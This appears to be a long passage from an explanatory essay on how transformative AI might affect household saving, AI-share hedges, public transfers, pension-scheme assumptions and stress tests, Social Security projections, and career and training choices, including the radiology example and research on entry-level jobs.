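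The hedge can lose money in the meantime, as the market fall of autumn 2026 showed. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A saver with $50,000 in a fund that tracked the index would have had about $37,500 left. On 11 November, Fortune put Nvidia's recent loss at $450 billion and warned that millions of retirement accounts were exposed.

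A fall like that would mean the hedge had failed only if it came while AI was taking people's jobs. Fire insurance also loses money in years without a fire. Chen's model implies large swings. If investors lower the annual chance of a singularity from 1% to 0.5%, AI shares lose 42% of their value, even though no company's earnings have fallen. But the fall does show the danger of relying on the hedge. In an investment bust, a worker at an AI company could lose both their job and their savings within months, and might have to sell the shares when prices are lowest to pay the rent.

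For most people, a broad share fund is a better compromise. The S&P 500 already contains a lot of AI companies, so anyone with a fund that tracks it owns part of the hedge. The index also includes firms that would gain from using cheap AI if competition drove down AI sellers' profits.

### Would public transfers replace savings?

If governments shared out the gains from AI, people would need less savings of their own. In the example with the $27,000 saver, suppose the state topped up a displaced worker's income from $9,000 to $40,000. The best amount to save would return to $20,000, as in a world without AI, whether γ is 1 or 3. If the worker thought the top-up had only a 50% chance of happening, the best amount would be $24,000 or $25,000, depending on γ, so an uncertain promise of transfers replaces only part of the extra saving.

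There would probably be enough money to keep the promise. Chen also considers a much larger singularity, in which total consumption grows tenfold but the typical household's own consumption halves. Taxing the AI owners' consumption at 30% and giving the proceeds to households would raise their consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if more than a quarter of the money were wasted. It is unclear whether governments would collect the tax and share it out.

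The type of tax would matter too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares proposals and concludes that only policies aimed at capital income would keep working once AI can do every essential task. These include a basic income funded by taxes on capital and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in the machines. A basic income funded by taxes on wages would shrink as wages fell. Redistribution would be harder in countries whose AI is foreign-owned, because much of the income would go abroad before their governments could distribute it.

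Existing programmes are much smaller than that. The US government gives babies an investment account with $1,000 in it (Fortune, March). At a real return of 5%, the money would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. The average retiree's Social Security payment is $2,095 a month (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*). Fortune reported in November that Social Security was six years from an automatic 22% cut, which would reduce that payment to about $1,630. Congress will probably act before then. But Social Security gets most of its money from a tax on wages, so displacement of workers would weaken it, while a broad boom would strengthen it, as Schrager points out.

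Counting on transfers makes more sense for people who expect a broad boom than for people who expect displacement, and the first group needs them less. Means-tested help might penalise people who had saved, but that is a weak reason to save nothing, because nobody yet knows the rules.

### What to change in practice

Households have a stronger reason to change how they save than how much they save. It is unclear whether the reasons to save more outweigh the reasons to save less, but a household can be fairly sure that it would be better off in most futures with savings it can easily withdraw.

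An employer match is worth taking even on quite short timelines. A common US formula adds 50 cents to each dollar the worker contributes, up to 6% of pay. Someone earning $80,000 contributes $4,800 and gets another $2,400. If they took out all $7,200 early, they would owe income tax on the whole amount plus the usual 10% penalty. At a 22% tax rate, they would keep $4,896, about 31% more than the $3,744 they would have kept by taking the $4,800 as wages. However, workers often can't withdraw freely until they leave the job, and some employers take back part of the match from people who leave in the first few years. Skipping the match might therefore make sense for a worker who expects the world to end in two years, but someone who expects ten more years has time to use the money.

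Tiarsmith rightly counts the lost employer match as a cost of Soares's approach. Suppose someone stops contributing $500 a month at 32 and starts again at 42. With a 4% real return, they would have about $192,000 less at 67, or $288,000 less if they also lost a 50% match. Making up the $192,000 would take an extra $4,600 a year from age 42, which would be painful but possible for someone with a good salary, but not for a worker whose wages had fallen because of AI.

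The case for contributing beyond the employer match is less clear, and it depends more on how easily savers can withdraw the money. Americans can take their own contributions out of a Roth IRA, a retirement account funded from taxed income, at any time without tax or penalty. Savers in a British private pension generally can't withdraw money until age 55, or 57 from April 2028. Someone who gives transformative AI a high chance within 15 years has good reason to prefer an accessible account, even with a slightly worse tax break, because they could draw on the money if they lost their job at 45.

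Paying off expensive debt is the easiest choice to justify. Paying off a credit card that charges 20% is equivalent to earning a guaranteed 20%, which is more than the expected return on nearly any share. It also lowers the household's bills if someone loses a job to AI or the AI boom collapses. Only someone who expected the world to end within months would do better to keep the debt.

In a broad boom, fixed-rate mortgage payments shrink relative to income, so there is no hurry to clear the loan, but a displaced worker would owe the same amount out of a much smaller wage. Paying the mortgage down early often doesn't protect against this, because a lump sum shortens the loan but usually leaves the monthly payment unchanged. On a $300,000 loan over 30 years at 6%, that payment is about $1,800, so $20,000 kept in a savings account instead would cover 11 months of payments after a layoff.

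Households can't buy much insurance against losing a job to AI, so they have to rely mainly on cash savings. State unemployment benefits in most of the US last for up to 26 weeks. Private policies that cover loan repayments typically pay for a year or so, and insurers would face the problem described earlier, in which one cause produces thousands of claims at once. Only 55% of American adults have an emergency fund equal to three months of expenses, according to a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, and fewer than half could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. For the other 45%, building that fund comes before deciding whether to buy AI shares, and it would help in every scenario except extinction and unlimited abundance.

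People who decide to save less should think about how to spend the money. Rushing through a list of lifetime ambitions makes sense if AI is likely to end the chance to fulfil them, but if AI is likely to bring abundance, most of them will be cheaper later.

### Have households changed their saving?

No published study appears to link people's AI timelines to what they actually save, so it is unknown whether many households have followed Soares or done the reverse.

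The most detailed US evidence comes from the Boston Fed. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses a national survey of about 1,300 household heads, conducted in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings over the next year rose from 11% to 21%. After accounting for income, recent saving and other differences, workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than those who didn't.

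That is the opposite of precautionary saving, but these workers had not necessarily given up on the future. Some may already have been short of money or have expected to lose their income soon. In 2025, workers who could afford less than the year before were also more likely to expect to save less, and this effect was about twice as large as that of AI fears. The survey also measured expectations, not bank balances. The researchers define saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who planned to move money from a savings account into shares could have counted as saving less.

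By contrast, *Threats of AI?*, a Luxembourg study by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, found that workers who saw a greater risk from AI and other new technology contributed more to voluntary pension plans, especially if their jobs were less stable. Its measure is closer to real behaviour than the Boston Fed's. Both results may be right, since workers with spare income can respond to fear by saving more, while those already struggling can't. Neither study separates people who expect ordinary automation from those who expect transformative AI.

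Other surveys measure worry about AI and retirement. In an October 2026 survey by the pension provider TIAA, 40% of respondents, and 51% of those in Generation Z, called AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans (Cameron, *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*). In a survey by the financial company Thrivent, nearly half of Americans doubted that they would ever fully retire. Younger people were especially afraid of AI's effect on jobs (Cohen, 2026, *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds*). Yet data from Fidelity, which runs many US workplace plans, have shown record retirement saving rates (Knowledge at Wharton, *automatic enrollment tax fears and the 401k surge*). Employers now enrol many workers automatically, so contributions could stay high even if workers' expectations about the future had changed.

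Only an experiment could show whether timelines themselves change behaviour, and the closest is one in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts for transformative AI ranging from 2026 to 2060. Shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but hardly changed when they expected job losses or how much they supported government help, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). If a forecast of 2026 barely changed people's expectations about their own jobs, it probably wouldn't have changed their pension contributions much either.

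## Should pension systems change their assumptions?

Workers in a defined contribution pension get whatever their account has earned, so they face the same choices as any other saver. A defined benefit pension promises an income, usually for life. Somebody else decides how much money to set aside for it, based on assumptions about investment returns, wages and lifespans over the next 60 years or more.

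### How a scheme values its promises

An actuary forecasts each payment the scheme will owe, multiplies it by the chance that the member will be alive to receive it, and discounts the result to its present value. The sum of these values is the scheme's liabilities. The scheme's funding ratio is its assets divided by its liabilities.

Take a payment of $10,000 due in 30 years to a worker who is now 40. If 85% of such workers live to 70, the expected payment is $8,500. At a discount rate of 4%, its value today is

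8,500 ÷ 1.04^30 = $2,621

Raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% lowers the present value by 25%, to $1,967. The same increase lowers the value of a payment due in 10 years by 9% and of one due in 50 years by 38%.

The scheme will still owe the worker $10,000. A rise in market interest rates helps only if the scheme's assets lose less value than its liabilities. A scheme that bought 30-year bonds to match the payment gains nothing, because the bonds also lose about 25%. A scheme holding cash gains a lot, because it can now buy those bonds more cheaply. The board of a US public fund might raise its assumed return, and so its discount rate, because it expects an AI boom. The fund's liabilities would fall immediately, but it would still have to earn the extra return.

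### The five scenarios for a pension scheme

The table shows how each scenario would probably affect a scheme that holds both shares and bonds. The entries are informed guesses, especially for lifespans.

| Scenario | Discount rate | Assets | Wages and contributions | Lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change | Little change | Returns near those assumed | Grow slowly | Rise slowly |
| Broad boom | Higher | Shares probably gain, existing bonds lose value | Rise, along with pensions linked to pay | Longer if medicine advances |
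| Boom that displaces labour | Could rise or fall | Owners of AI capital gain most | Shrink with the payroll | Longer, at least for some members |
| Catastrophe | Irrelevant afterwards | Worthless | Stop | Cut short |
| Investment bust | Probably lower, unless lenders become nervous | AI shares and some company bonds lose value | Fall with layoffs | Little change |

If AI displaced workers, pension systems that own capital would fare very differently from those that tax wages. A scheme closed to new members that owns a lot of shares might end up with a surplus, even if the employer behind it laid off most of its staff. A state pension that pays today's retirees from a tax on today's wages would lose income and own few assets that had gained value.

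Investment busts are the most familiar of these risks, and pension schemes have survived several. A broad boom would help schemes by raising both returns and contributions. But if scientific progress drove the boom, it could also lengthen lives, and schemes would have to pay pensions for longer.

### Longer lives and higher returns

Suppose a 45-year-old has earned an inflation-linked pension of $10,000 a year, payable from 65. The table shows how much a scheme needs today to fund this pension, depending on its real return and how many annual payments it makes.

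| Real return | 20 payments | 25 payments | 30 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $84,800 | $99,300 | $111,800 |
| 4% | $64,500 | $74,100 | $82,100 |

As with the annuities, five extra years of life raise the cost by 17%. If the return also rises permanently by one percentage point, the scheme needs 13% less than it did at the start. At that higher return, even ten extra years would leave it slightly better off.

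But the higher return would have to last about 16 years to pay for five extra years of life. If it fell back to 3% after ten years, a scheme facing 25 payments would need about $90,200, or 6% more than in the original case. A temporary investment boom that produced a permanent medical advance would therefore leave many schemes worse off.

Faster wage growth would also raise pensions in the many older schemes that base them on a worker's final salary. If wages grow one percentage point a year faster for the 20 years before retirement, the pension will be about 22% larger. With 25 payments and a permanent 4% return, the scheme would need about 7% more than in the starting case. Contributions would also rise with wages, but the scheme has already collected those for the worker's past service.

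### The 2026 Social Security report

The trustees of Social Security, the US state pension, publish 75-year projections. Their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) raised the projected long-run deficit from 3.82% to 4.42% of taxable payroll, mainly because they now expect fewer births. It projects that the programme's reserves, including those for disability benefits, will run out in 2034.

AI barely affects these projections. The trustees raised assumed productivity growth for 2025–35 by 0.05 percentage points a year, which adds about 0.5% to output per hour by 2035. They left the long-run assumption at 1.63% a year. They had set their main assumptions in February, before the AI advances of mid-2026.

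*The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), by the Social Security Administration's actuaries, explains the long-run figure. The actuaries see an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the economy and prompts further inventions, but no consensus on how much it will raise productivity growth or for how long. They write that any boost from AI will help lift growth from its slow recent pace to the rate the trustees already assume.

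The existing assumption is that productivity will grow by 1.63% a year. It grew by 1.36% a year from 2005 to 2024, so if everything else carried on as before, AI would have to add 0.27 points a year just to meet the assumption. The assumption doesn't depend on AI, since growth averaged 1.78% over the 65 years to 2024 and 1.90% from 2019 to 2024. But anyone who adds a modest AI boost to 1.63% may be counting some of that boost twice.

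The actuaries' method leaves little room for a larger boost. They assume 2% productivity growth for private businesses outside farming, and zero for government and non-profits, because statisticians measure those sectors' output by its cost. If AI let a tax office handle twice as many cases with the same staff, measured productivity would hardly change. The trustees also publish a pessimistic alternative, with long-run productivity growth of 1.33%, and an optimistic one, with growth of 1.93%, which is still well below a broad boom.

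A broad boom would help less than it might seem, because a new retiree's benefit depends on past average wages. The benefit rises with prices only after retirement. Permanently raising real wage growth from 1.14% to 2.14% a year would reduce the programme's costs by about 9% relative to payroll, by a rough calculation that assumes retirees are spread evenly over the 20 years after they claim. Costs average around 18% of payroll over the period, so this would save about 1.6 percentage points, or a little over a third of the deficit.

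Displacement would be much worse. The actuaries assume that employees' total compensation keeps a constant share of GDP in the long run. In 2026, Social Security costs 15.37% of taxable payroll, and its non-interest income is 12.91%. If AI moved a fifth of that payroll into profits without changing GDP, income would fall to about 10.3% of the original payroll, while existing retirees' benefits would stay the same. The annual gap would double. Benefits for new retirees would eventually fall with wages, which would solve the funding problem by making those retirees poorer.

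### Munnell's criticism

In *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, the economist Alicia Munnell (2026) welcomes the lower birth-rate assumption but is not persuaded by the case for the new productivity and mortality assumptions. The productivity and earnings changes reduce the programme's deficit by 0.10% of payroll, and the assumption of higher death rates reduces it by 0.09%. Without these changes, the deficit would be about 4.6% of payroll.

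Munnell notes that the actuaries' document is neutral about whether productivity will accelerate, yet the trustees raised their ten-year forecast of productivity growth by 0.05 points, to 1.62% a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects about 1.3% for 2026–36. The gap between the two forecasts matters much more than the trustees' revision, because over ten years it amounts to about 3% of output per hour.

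The earnings assumption deserves more attention than Munnell gives it. The Social Security Trustees raised their assumption for annual real earnings growth in 2025–35 by 0.28 percentage points, more than five times as much as they raised their assumption for productivity growth. Something other than productivity must account for most of that rise, and so probably for most of the 0.10% improvement.

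On mortality, Munnell compares the trustees' forecast of life expectancy at birth in 2056, 81.8 years, with the CBO's 82.3 and the Census Bureau's 83.8. Munnell adds that Americans die younger than people in other rich countries, which leaves room for improvement, and that weight-loss drugs could help. This criticism of the mortality assumption is stronger than the one about productivity. Several estimates of AI's effect are large enough to justify raising the productivity assumption by 0.05 points. Expecting Americans to die sooner than previously forecast, however, moves the trustees further from the other agencies and leaves the programme less prepared for AI to speed up medical research.

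The interest rate assumption may be wrong in the other direction. The trustees assume a long-run real rate of 2.3%, or 2.8% in their optimistic alternative, while the 30-year real yield was around 3% at the start of December. A higher rate would shrink the calculated 75-year deficit, because the largest shortfalls are far in the future, but it would hardly delay the date when the reserves run out.

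### What other official forecasters assume about AI

Most official forecasters now include a small AI effect. The figures below come from AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*; *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster; and *Assessing global potential output growth* (2026), by the Bank of Canada economists de Munnik, Muiruri and colleagues. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

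| Forecaster | Effect of AI on annual productivity growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, reported by AEI | 0.1 points | 2026–36 |
| Office for Budget Responsibility, central case | Part of a 0.2-point rise in total factor productivity growth | Phased in over ten years from the early 2030s |
| de Munnik and colleagues, United States | 0.4 points, total factor productivity | Next ten years |
| de Munnik and colleagues, euro area | 0.2 points, total factor productivity | Projections to 2029 |

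The Canadian estimate is a staff calculation, not the Bank's official position. De Munnik and colleagues used Acemoglu's formula, which gives about 0.07% a year with his own figures. They assumed that AI affects more tasks and saves more on each, and got a result almost six times as large. The estimate therefore depends heavily on judgements about those two inputs. The formula counts savings on existing tasks but leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up invention, which they list as a reason the effect could be larger.

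The Office for Budget Responsibility cites estimates that AI will add between under 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. In November 2025 it expected most of the effect in the second half of the following decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). Even 0.8 points a year would raise output per hour by only about 8% over ten years, less than half of one year's growth in Korinek and Suh's simulation. All these forecasts therefore describe modest change or, at most, a weak broad boom.

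The forecasters do test larger changes, though they tend to test bigger downsides than upsides. The OBR's high-productivity scenario adds 0.4 points a year to productivity growth and makes GDP almost 17% larger by 2075–76. Its low scenario subtracts 1.2 points and makes GDP 35% smaller. Neither scenario was designed to represent transformative AI. The high one is based on Britain's growth before the financial crisis, and the low one on its growth since.

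A separate OBR test comes closer to modelling the displacement of workers. GDP stays the same, but more of it goes to profits. On average, Britain takes 46% of wages in tax and 27% of profits, so every £100 that moves from wages to profits costs the government £19. In this test, tax revenue is lower than in the central case by nearly 4% of GDP. The state pension would make the problem worse because it would rise even if wages fell. Under the "triple lock", it goes up each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%.

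In 2025, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected that government debt would reach 156% of GDP by 2055, but only 113% if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would include a bigger AI boost than the CBO's 0.1 points. But he warned that faster growth improves the budget only if the government doesn't spend money responding to the disruption, and he expects and wants it to respond. A pension board should be just as cautious about assuming that extra tax revenue will be available for pensions.

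Official forecasts account for the effect of growth on discount rates. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because of faster productivity growth and partly because of higher government debt. Of the two, only faster productivity growth makes pension promises easier to afford.

### Scenario work at large funds

USS, which runs pensions for British university staff, has worked with the University of Exeter on four climate scenarios that cover growth, inflation and energy. Its asset allocation team uses them to choose investments, according to USS's *Why bold policy and smart investment are critical* (2025). USS describes AI as a tool for monitoring these scenarios, but the same method would suit scenarios about AI. In Net Zero Investor's *Tipping points could become material over five to ten years*, USS explains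 that it looks five to ten years ahead, considers ranges of outcomes and judges which are more plausible without giving them precise probabilities.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which manages Norway's oil fund, has tested a scenario in which AI shares fall sharply, and estimated that the fund could lose around a third of its value. The scenario is an investment bust and the fund owes no individual pensions, so the test doesn't cover longer lives or shrinking contributions, which a pension scheme would have to add.

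Pension funds could start from existing AI scenarios. British officials have tested policies against scenarios for 2030 that the government developed in 2023, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Most of today's workers will still be decades from retirement in 2030, so a pension scheme would have to extend those scenarios.

### Exposure through shares and bonds

Many pension schemes already have a large position in AI through index funds, without having decided to take one. An index fund holds companies in proportion to their market value, so its AI holdings grow as AI companies' share prices rise. At the end of 2025, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up about 40% of the index, and most of them were building AI or selling chips for it.

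Suppose a scheme has $9 billion of assets and $10 billion of liabilities, and keeps half its assets in an S&P 500 fund. It then has $1.8 billion in the ten largest companies. If those shares fall by half and the rest of the index by 10%, the scheme loses $1.17 billion, and its funding ratio drops from 90% to 78%.

Selling the AI shares wouldn't necessarily make the scheme safer. If AI displaced office workers, a city that relies on taxing their wages would struggle to rescue its pension fund, so the fund has a reason to own companies that would profit from the displacement. A chip maker's pension fund has less reason to own AI shares, because an AI bust would hurt the employer and the investments together. Boards should compare their AI holdings with the risks to whoever would have to make up a shortfall.

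AI companies also affect pension schemes that own none of their shares. US companies usually base their pension discount rates on the yields of corporate bonds rated AA or better. Several large AI companies have had such ratings and have borrowed heavily. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, when S&P rated the company AA−.

If AI companies account for a fifth of the qualifying bonds and pay half a percentage point more than the others, they raise the average yield by 0.1 percentage points. For a scheme whose average payment is 15 years away, that reduces calculated liabilities by about 1.4%, or $140 million out of $10 billion, even though the scheme owes its pensioners the same amount as before.

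The effect could reverse in a bust. If ratings agencies downgraded the AI companies, their bonds would drop out of the discount rate calculation, the rate would fall and the scheme's liabilities would rise just as its shares lost value. If the companies kept their ratings while lenders became nervous, yields would rise and the scheme would look healthier than it was. A board can check for this by valuing its liabilities with and without AI companies' bonds in the discount rate calculation.

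### What trustees may do

Trustees of private-sector US schemes must follow the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which requires them to act solely in members' interests, show the care of a prudent expert, and diversify to limit the risk of large losses. Courts judge trustees mainly on how they reached a decision and what they knew at the time, rather than on the result. Trustees can therefore study AI forecasts and adjust a portfolio in response, but they would find it much harder to defend staking the fund on a single AI timeline.

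The law often gives pension systems less freedom over assumptions than over investments. Federal rules largely determine the discount rates that US corporate schemes use for funding, so trustees can't raise those rates just because they expect a boom. British trustees must choose prudent assumptions, which makes it easier for them to add a margin for longer lives than to cut contributions in the hope of higher returns. State law governs US public funds, whose boards usually have more discretion. Social Security's trustees can publish different forecasts, but only Congress can change the programme's taxes and benefits.

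These duties also limit the use of catastrophe forecasts. No scheme can pay a pension after human extinction, but lower contributions would leave it short in every other scenario. This weighs against cutting contributions to raise members' wages now, even if a board expects extinction. Members who want to spend sooner can use their other savings.

### Central assumptions or stress tests?

The argument for changing central assumptions is that they should be best estimates. If a board sees a 20% chance of a boom but leaves it out, the estimate is wrong, and today's workers may pay more than they need to. The CBO's 0.1-point adjustment follows this principle, even if the figure looks too low.

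However, an average leaves out most of what matters to a pension fund. Suppose a board expects returns of 7% a year in an ordinary future, 9% in a boom and 4% after a bust, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The average is 7.1%, so the central assumption barely changes. But over 30 years, a dollar would grow to about $7.60 in the ordinary future, $13.30 in the boom and $3.20 after the bust.

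Raising the expected return also lets boards cut contributions immediately, but it may take decades to find out that the assumption was too high. By then, some of the workers and employers who benefited will have left the system. In 2001, Congress similarly spent a projected surplus that never arrived.

A stress test instead shows whether the fund could cope. The table shows several tests of the $10 billion scheme above. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that all members resemble the 45-year-old in the earlier example and that higher returns don't change the price of the scheme's existing assets.

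| Test | Assets | Liabilities | Funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $9.0bn | $10.0bn | 90% |
| AI shares fall by half, others by 10% | $7.8bn | $10.0bn | 78% |
| Members live five years longer | $9.0bn | $11.7bn | 77% |
| Both of these | $7.8bn | $11.7bn | 67% |
| Five extra years, returns one point higher for ten years | $9.0bn | $10.6bn | 85% |
| Five extra years, returns one point higher for good | $9.0bn | $8.7bn | 103% |

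The last two rows differ only in how long the higher returns last, which nobody can know in advance. A board that cut contributions because it expected the outcome in the last row could easily get the one in the row above.

A board can run stress tests, file the results and change nothing, so each test should lead to a decision. After the first test, the board might limit how much it holds in any ten companies. After the test for longer lives, it might ask reinsurers for the price of a longevity swap. It shouldn't wait for national mortality tables to show an improvement, because reinsurers will also read the medical trials and raise their prices before then.

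Most schemes would do better to make small changes to their central assumptions as productivity data, death rates and market yields justify them, and to use stress tests for the large AI scenarios. The exception is lifespans. A board should consider raising its lifespan assumptions early, because forecasters have underestimated lifespans for decades and a scheme can't take back a lifetime income once it has promised one.

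## Should people choose different training and careers?

Students pay for most of their training before they earn anything from it, and they can't sell it to someone else if the job they trained for disappears. A pension scheme, by contrast, can adjust its contributions for decades after promising benefits.

### Training as an investment

Suppose a qualification raises its holder's pay by w a year for N years. The holder discounts future pay at a rate r. The hazard rate h is the yearly chance that AI wipes out the extra pay. Extra pay that is due in t years is worth e^(−rt) as much as the same amount today, and the holder receives it with probability e^(−ht). Adding up the whole career gives

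value = w × (1 − e^(−(r+h)N)) / (r + h)

With r at 3% and a 40-year career, the qualification is worth about 23 years of extra pay if h is zero, 12 years if h is 5%, and 7.6 years if h is 10%.

If the wage premium has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, it has an even chance of lasting seven years. That matches the Metaculus median of 2033 for AGI, if the premium disappears as soon as AGI arrives. At 5% a year, it has an even chance of lasting 14 years, until about Erdil's date of 2040. Both rates are pessimistic readings of those forecasts, since employers may be slow to replace people.

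The formula gives the premium's value as of the first day of work. Study delays that day, and AI could eliminate the premium before then. The table shows the value today, in years of extra pay.

| Annual hazard | Work starts now | After a four-year degree | After ten years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.3 | 20.7 | 17.3 |
| 5% | 12.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

For example, a school leaver might choose between earning $40,000 a year immediately and paying $10,000 a year in fees to study for four years, then earning $70,000 a year. Studying costs $50,000 a year in fees and lost wages. After discounting, the total cost equals about 6.3 years of the $30,000 wage premium. The degree is therefore worthwhile at a 5% hazard but not at 10%, with the break-even point a little over 7%.

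This calculation assumes that the $40,000 job is safe. But almost a quarter of Americans aged 22 to 27 without a degree work in sales or office support, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), and AI could automate many of those jobs too. Suppose each of the two jobs independently has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, and someone who can get neither lives on $20,000. At graduation the degree is then worth about $447,000, compared with $360,000 if the $40,000 job is safe. The degree is worth more because the graduate job sometimes survives when the $40,000 job doesn't.

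The formula also leaves out a degree's benefits other than higher pay in one occupation. A degree can help someone change careers or get a work visa, and many students enjoy studying. Those benefits are a reason to accept a somewhat higher hazard, but not to borrow heavily for a course that leads to a single vulnerable job.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, but added that "it might be ten years", according to Inside Story. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling.

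Hinton was soon right on a narrow test. In 2017 an AI model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a radiologist's daily work. Their accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points at a different hospital, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), a summary of Mousa's article.

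Medical students took the warning seriously. Reeder and Lee surveyed 463 students at 32 US medical schools in early 2020 and concluded that AI made them significantly less likely to choose radiology (AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*). In a British survey of 484 students, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology (AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology*). Another survey asked students to rank the specialties twice. Radiology was the first choice of 84 students when they ignored AI and 70 when they took it into account, a drop of one-sixth (AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*).

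Applications did not collapse. From 2017 to 2021, annual applications to US diagnostic radiology programmes ranged from 2,274 in 2019 to 2,577 in 2021, according to *Diversity in radiology*. There might have been more without the warning, but even in 2025, a record year, these programmes offered only 1,208 places, so fear of AI probably affected who became a radiologist more than how many people did.

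Those who ignored Hinton and became radiologists have done well so far. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa uses a lower figure, $520,000, which is 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over that decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology jobs, and a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days.

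Demand held up for several reasons. Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, supervise scans and carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. AI has also made imaging faster and cheaper, so doctors order more of it, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

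Hinton later said the prediction was only about image analysis. Even within that scope, it was too optimistic about how quickly one system would handle the full range of scans. The bigger mistake was to base advice about jobs only on a forecast of what AI could do. Such advice also required forecasting regulation, legal liability, demand for scans and what radiologists would do with the time they saved. Gans makes a similar distinction and points out that these questions were outside Hinton's expertise.

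Gans also argues that if AI hasn't harmed radiologists, whose jobs seemed so vulnerable, other workers can feel safer. This is less convincing, because few office jobs have a payment rule that requires a licensed human. Radiology's rule could also change. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

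It is also too early to judge how the choice turned out for the students who made it. Someone who entered medical school in 2016 would have finished training in about 2025 or 2026, with about 30 years of work ahead. Hinton's advice was wrong about the first decade, but most of the return on that person's training depends on the next three decades.

### What has happened to entry-level jobs?

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing entry-level employment comes from payroll data held by ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) uses these data to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms until June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on. Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed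 groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because firms dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people delegate tasks to AI rather than use it to help them do the tasks themselves. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners.

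Other results make the effect look smaller or less certain. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. From 2022 to 2024, a large national survey showed a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data.

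Government payroll records give some support to the ADP results. Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, finds in *You're (not) Hired* (2026) that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the most exposed industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. Changes in interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms have less reason to hire them. It is also most common in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. Analysed separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted that by 2025 the junior share of hires would fall about five percentage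 points more in highly exposed occupations than in much less exposed ones. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained and most of the AI effect disappeared.

Economists including Natalia Emanuel of the New York Fed similarly estimate that remote work explains about 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to Moneywise's *NY Fed research finds you're more likely to get a remote job*. But their comparison ends in 2024, when AI was much less capable. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as ADP data allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring.

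The timing suggests that both remote work and AI matter. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. AI can't explain that initial decline. But the gap in the ADP data widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, when remote work was no longer new. Remote work could have delayed effects, but AI is a more natural explanation for the recent widening.

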